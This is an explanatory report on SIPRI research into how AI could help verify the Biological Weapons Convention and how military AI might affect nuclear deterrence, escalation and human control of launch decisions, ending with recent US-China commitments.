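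UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the tenth session, the last before the group's mandate expires, for 7–11 December 2026. As it opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even if the session succeeds, members probably can't put its main decisions into effect before the 2027 review conference, eight years after "Bio Plus X". Meyer has warned that if that conference merely starts another process, members may have to wait until 2032.

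### SIPRI's 2026 paper on enforcing the ban

In March 2026, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley examined in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* how AI and distributed ledgers could help governments carry out their existing duties. Distributed ledgers, such as blockchain, are shared records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Most of their proposals need no new treaty body, so governments could pursue them even if the Geneva talks failed.

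AI could check a laboratory's records of samples, supplies and staff access for unusual patterns, such as somebody withdrawing a sample more often than normal. An inspector would then decide whether there was an innocent explanation. Drug manufacturers already use similar methods to monitor production, but there is little public evidence about their use in laboratory oversight.

One proposal was to record "hashes" of export documents on a shared ledger. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing one letter in the file produces a different code. Suppose a company wants to sell a university abroad a fermenter, which can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons. The licensing authority asks for an end-user certificate, in which the university states who it is and how it will use the machine. Once the authority approves the certificate, it records the document's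 hash on the ledger.

When the fermenter reaches a transit country, customs officers calculate the hash of its accompanying certificate and compare it with the hash in the ledger. If a smuggler has changed the destination on the certificate, the hashes will not match. The ledger also records the time of every authorized change. Each company and government can see only certain parts of the ledger, which protects commercial secrets.

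A matching code proves only that the certificate is the one the authority approved. If a front company had submitted a convincing forgery at the start, the codes would still match. Smith and colleagues suggested digital identity checks to make such forgery harder, but even a genuine certificate can't show what the university will do with the fermenter after delivery. A hacker might also learn sensitive information from the dates and names on the ledger.

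The participating governments would need compatible software and a provider they all trusted. Commercial experience is discouraging, since IBM and the shipping company Maersk closed TradeLens, their blockchain platform for trade documents, after too few companies joined. An authority could also use an ordinary digital signature to protect certificates from tampering. A shared ledger is therefore most useful where several governments need a common record and none wants another to control it.

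AI could also help exporters work out whether a product needs a licence. Smith and colleagues reported that general-purpose AI assistants often made mistakes when given a control list and a product description, because the lists have many layers of conditions and exceptions. Newer models may do better. Some companies and research institutes were instead developing tools that take researchers through a series of questions and pass difficult cases to compliance staff. Smith and colleagues wanted an official to make the final decision in every case, which would also make somebody accountable for errors.

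The case for AI is strongest in routine reporting. The BWC invites its members to submit annual reports on matters such as laboratories, vaccine production and disease outbreaks. By mid-2025, 136 of the 189 members had submitted at least one report since 2020, but only 60 had done so every year, and 35 had never submitted one since the system began in 1987. Smith and colleagues blamed staff shortages and a lack of continuity more than political resistance. AI could extract information from different ministries' files and flag when a laboratory listed one year was missing the next. This would help governments that want to report but struggle with the work, though it would do little about a government that was hiding a weapons programme.

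### The dispute over AI verification

In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Such a system might search scientific publications, satellite images and members' own reports for anomalies worth investigating. Researchers are already exploring machine learning for similar work in nuclear safeguards, the checks meant to ensure that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

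Smith and colleagues were sceptical because the available data are incomplete and easy to misread, and because peaceful research often looks the same as prohibited work, which the BWC distinguishes by purpose. Suppose the world had 10,000 relevant laboratories, five of which were breaking the ban, and an AI system identified four of the five but also flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Its list would contain about 104 laboratories, of which about 100 had done nothing wrong. Inspectors could visit every laboratory on the list, but the BWC does not have any.

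A more accurate system would produce a shorter list, but an accused government could still dispute the data or the model. The BWC has no institution to hear such a challenge and no agreed standard of evidence, so Smith and colleagues feared that AI findings would deepen disagreements instead of building confidence. Members would first have to agree on what verification should involve. CBW Events reported that, at the August 2026 session, the United States itself raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification.

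## How SIPRI linked AI to nuclear risk, from 2019 to 2026

People worried about computers and nuclear weapons long before SIPRI's project began. SIPRI published a book on AI and arms control in 1987. At about the same time, according to Topychkanov in the South Asian volume, an Indian minister warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command and control systems could become increasingly automated.

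Older military software followed rules that programmers had written. By 2018, newer systems were using machine learning to recognize a vehicle in a photograph or help a drone fly without a pilot. These systems were brittle, as Brockmann and colleagues also noted, and their designers couldn't fully trace how they reached a result.

### The three regional volumes

In Boulanin's Euro-Atlantic volume, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argued that the greatest danger might come from AI in conventional warfare. Armed forces could win quickly if their machines made decisions faster than people can, and their opponents could "lose at machine speed". A government that feared such a defeat, and doubted that its nuclear forces would survive, might let commanders use nuclear weapons early in a war or might adopt launch on warning. In the worst case it might strike first, although Horowitz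 considered this unlikely. He added that anything else that speeds up war, such as hypersonic missiles, could have the same effect.

Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich worried about "entanglement", meaning that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten nuclear ones. For example, drone swarms might help find mobile missile launchers. The United States had also signalled in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack, a position that Russia already held.

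The contributors disagreed about whether AI could undermine the assumption that missile submarines are safe from attack. Rickli thought it could, but Boulanin doubted this in his own chapter, because underwater sensors have a short range and the submarines patrol vast areas.

In the East Asian volume, Saalman was concerned about signalling, or how states show one another what they intend. Several countries in the region leave it unclear whether a weapon carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead, as China does with its DF-ZF hypersonic glide vehicle. An officer who detects such a weapon in flight may have to assume it is nuclear. Contributors also thought AI could help weaker states catch up, but feared that stronger states would use it to extend their lead. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed "psychological anxiety" among five ways in which AI could affect strategic stability.

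The East Asian experts had more confidence in machines, which they saw as applying objective criteria and avoiding human error. Several Euro-Atlantic contributors instead cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov could not establish that the alarm was false but reported it as false, partly because an attack with so few missiles made no sense. Sauer credited him with preventing a probable nuclear escalation. Topychkanov pointed out that Petrov had no authority to order a launch and that other sources did not support the alarm, but he still considered the danger at the time high.

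Contributors to the South Asian volume thought that India and Pakistan were behind in military AI, and none endorsed the view that it could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future. Some wanted a binding international agreement to limit military AI, and one chapter proposed banning lethal autonomous weapons before states deployed them. Others preferred regional confidence-building measures, which Malinda Meegoda of the Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute in Sri Lanka discussed in a chapter on autonomous weapons. Unofficial talks between Chinese, Indian and Pakistani experts had gone well enough to make this approach look realistic. But a purely regional deal would be hard to sustain, because India measures itself against China, and China measures itself against the United States.

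### How AI could make deterrence more stable

In the final report of June 2020, Boulanin and colleagues described several ways AI could make nuclear-armed states more secure. Better analysis of satellite and radar data could give leaders clearer warning and more time to think. Software could predict when equipment will fail and help protect command systems from hackers. Uncrewed submarines might be harder to destroy than existing forces. Leaders could also practise for a crisis in computer war games such as SIGNAL. This online game from the University of California, Berkeley, records how players behave as a conflict escalates.

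AI might help inspectors too, by searching satellite images for signs of weapons work or picking out nuclear tests from earthquake data. But inspectors have few good examples to train such software on, and a government might deliberately feed it false data. Inspectors would also struggle to explain the software's findings to a government that denied cheating. SIPRI later raised the same difficulty about using AI to verify the biological weapons ban.

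The effect depends on which state gains the technology. If the weaker state uses AI to protect its missiles, both sides may become more confident that neither can win by attacking. If the stronger state does the same, its rival may feel even less secure.

### Four destabilizing applications

Boulanin and colleagues identified four applications that could undermine deterrence.

| Application | What AI might make possible | Why a rival might worry |
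|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Uncrewed vessels that find and follow missile submarines | Its safest nuclear weapons might not survive a first strike |
| Non-nuclear strategic strike | More accurate missiles, stealthier drones and better cyberattacks | It could lose nuclear forces or command systems to a conventional attack |
| Missile and area defence | Faster detection of incoming missiles, aircraft and ships | Its conventional forces might fail, making small nuclear weapons more tempting |
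| Autonomous nuclear delivery | Uncrewed aircraft or submarines with nuclear warheads | A fault or a hacker could cause a nuclear attack that nobody ordered |

Russia has the best-known project for delivering nuclear weapons autonomously, a nuclear-powered underwater drone called Poseidon with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. Operators cannot easily communicate with a vehicle deep underwater, so it would have to operate largely on its own. American commanders have rejected similar ideas. General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's strategic bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons.

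### From submarine detection to a riskier posture

The submarine case shows how a technology could cause trouble even if it worked badly. Suppose a country has four missile submarines that must pass through a narrow strait to reach the open ocean, and it usually keeps one on patrol. A rival stations cheap uncrewed vessels in the strait. They can report when a submarine leaves and perhaps try to follow it, though they can't search the whole ocean. Following a submarine would be much harder than spotting it, since navies already practise evading pursuers. Boulanin and colleagues thought such surveillance could worry China, France, India and the United Kingdom, which have few missile submarines and use routes that a rival could watch.

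If the country has only one submarine on patrol and its admirals see a 10 per cent chance of losing it, they see the same chance of losing every nuclear weapon they have at sea. With three submarines on patrol, each facing that risk independently, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The risks may not be independent, because a network that finds one submarine may find the others. Even so, a government with a small fleet has more reason to worry about a modest improvement in detection.

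The government might respond by putting its land-based missiles on higher alert and planning to launch them on warning. The rival detects these preparations by satellite and raises its own alert level. If radar on either side then indicates an attack, leaders have minutes to decide whether the warning is real. A false alarm is now more dangerous than it was before there were drones in the strait.

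This could happen even if the drones never found a submarine. The government can't inspect the rival's software, and it may fear that sensors that work poorly today will work well in ten years. It might also react by building more warheads, abandoning a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or automating part of its launch system. Boulanin and colleagues considered full automation unlikely in the major nuclear powers, but thought a state such as North Korea might be tempted if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike.

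### Why AI alone is unlikely to start a nuclear war

Participants in the SIPRI workshops doubted that fear of AI would by itself lead a state to raise its alert level. Boulanin and colleagues concluded more generally that it was "hard to imagine" AI alone being the decisive trigger for nuclear use. Political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much.

Two incidents support this view. In December 2016, China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later without serious damage to relations. In February 2019, India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory after a suicide attack killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons. These cases show that governments can contain a crisis, but not how leaders would behave in a longer war with faster weapons.

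One workshop participant described how AI might contribute to an escalating crisis that a telephone call could end. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object, and Russia puts its forces on high alert. The United States sees this and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear US ally, which has lost control of it and has not told Washington.

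Keeping people in charge of the machines would reduce the risk of accidents but not remove it. Operators may trust a system too much, or ignore a correct warning because they trust it too little. They may also watch an automated system for so long that, when it fails, they can't understand the situation in time. Boulanin and colleagues linked this problem to two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces.

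A Russian expert was more reassuring about nuclear warning systems. He said that incidents like Petrov's "happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert check any warning against several systems. Other participants replied that poorer or more anxious states might not be as careful. Checking also helps less if the systems share a weakness, so Boulanin and colleagues recommended training separate algorithms on different data.

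### The 2020 proposals

Boulanin and colleagues grouped their recommendations into four kinds of measure:

- **Awareness:** officials, companies and researchers should develop a shared vocabulary and a realistic understanding of the risks.
- **Transparency:** states should publish their policies on military AI, name officials whom other governments can contact and explain how people control AI in nuclear systems.
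- **Joint problem-solving:** rivals should work together on matters such as testing AI for safety.
- **Agreed limits:** nuclear-armed states should discuss restrictions on AI in their nuclear forces, including a possible ban on fully automated launch systems.

Two older ideas might do more to prevent the submarine crisis described above. If every nuclear-armed state promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia and the United States took their missiles off high alert, leaders would have more time to recognize a false alarm. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues favoured both steps but considered them unrealistic, and some Russian and American workshop participants opposed a universal no-first-use policy.

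A ban on automated launch looked more achievable because it would leave states free to use AI for other purposes. All the workshop participants were uncomfortable with full automation. But inspectors would have to examine a state's command software to check compliance, and no nuclear power is likely to allow that. Boulanin and colleagues suggested that such a ban might have to do without verification, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. The ban would also not cover submarine-hunting drones or missiles that threaten radars, and these uses of AI probably pose the more immediate danger.

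### Why "human in the loop" is too vague

SIPRI's later work put more emphasis on these conventional uses. In June 2025 SIPRI published a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer on how such uses could raise the risk of nuclear escalation. In October SIPRI warned that AI could help states with limited technology, including those without nuclear weapons, to disrupt an opponent's nuclear command systems. Governments without nuclear weapons might therefore contribute to a nuclear crisis.

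Specialists outside SIPRI have raised similar concerns. Writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Sethi (2026) described four ways military AI could unsettle deterrence, including by increasing fears that a second-strike force would not survive. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, argued that India and Pakistan were rapidly adding AI to their conventional forces and that this was already changing how a conflict between them might escalate. She did not think AI was running nuclear launch systems in either country. If Khan is right, AI has reached conventional weapons faster than Boulanin and colleagues forecast, since they expected the latest advances to take many years, perhaps decades, to become actual military capabilities.

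States broadly agree that people should control nuclear decisions, but SIPRI found that they have not clearly defined what this control covers. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. But a nuclear decision has many stages: sensors detect an object, analysts identify it, staff prepare options, a leader chooses one and crews carry out the order. If software handled every stage before the leader's choice, a human would still be in the loop but would know only what the software had reported.

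The Russian command system Perimetr, which first became operational in 1985, shows how broadly the phrase "human in the loop" can be applied. According to Topychkanov, if its sensors confirm a nuclear attack, the system contacts the General Staff for a decision on whether to retaliate. If nobody answers, it tries the "nuclear briefcase" and then the command centres of the missile forces. It starts a retaliatory launch only if none of them responds. Authorized commanders can cancel the process at any stage, so Topychkanov described the system as based on a human in the loop while also allowing fully automated operation. Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever activated all of Perimetr's functions. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was working again, but Boulanin and colleagues were more cautious and called later statements by President Vladimir Putin on the subject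 unsubstantiated.

Even a precise rule requiring human control of nuclear launches would leave out much of the danger from AI in conventional forces. Targeting software might recommend a strike on radars that also detect nuclear missiles, an officer might approve it, and the enemy's president might respond by ordering a nuclear launch. Both countries would have kept their promise of human control, but the conflict would still have escalated inadvertently. To prevent this, they would need to agree which targets to avoid, or at least tell each other which systems have a nuclear role.

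### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In 2020 no formal agreement prevented a nuclear-armed state from automating its launch system. Some governments have since made written political commitments, though these are not treaties. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Because the promise includes "informing" decisions, it also covers the warnings and analysis that reach a leader.

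In November 2024 a White House statement said Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This added China but covered less, since it mentioned only the decision itself.

The understanding between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi in November 2026 is harder to assess. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The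 AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but that wording is about AI in general and does not confirm a specific military commitment.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, but it requires only that humans be "involved", which is weaker than requiring human control. Many warships already carry Phalanx guns, which can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The promise changes little if switching on the gun counts as involvement, but otherwise both navies would have to give up a type of defence that ships have used for decades.

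The United States and China have made some progress on communication. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that after an earlier summit in September the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel resembles the contact points that Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020. It could help with a lost drone or a false alarm if it connects the officials who handle military emergencies and they answer quickly enough. Russia is not part of these arrangements, although it and the United States are the two countries that keep nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes.
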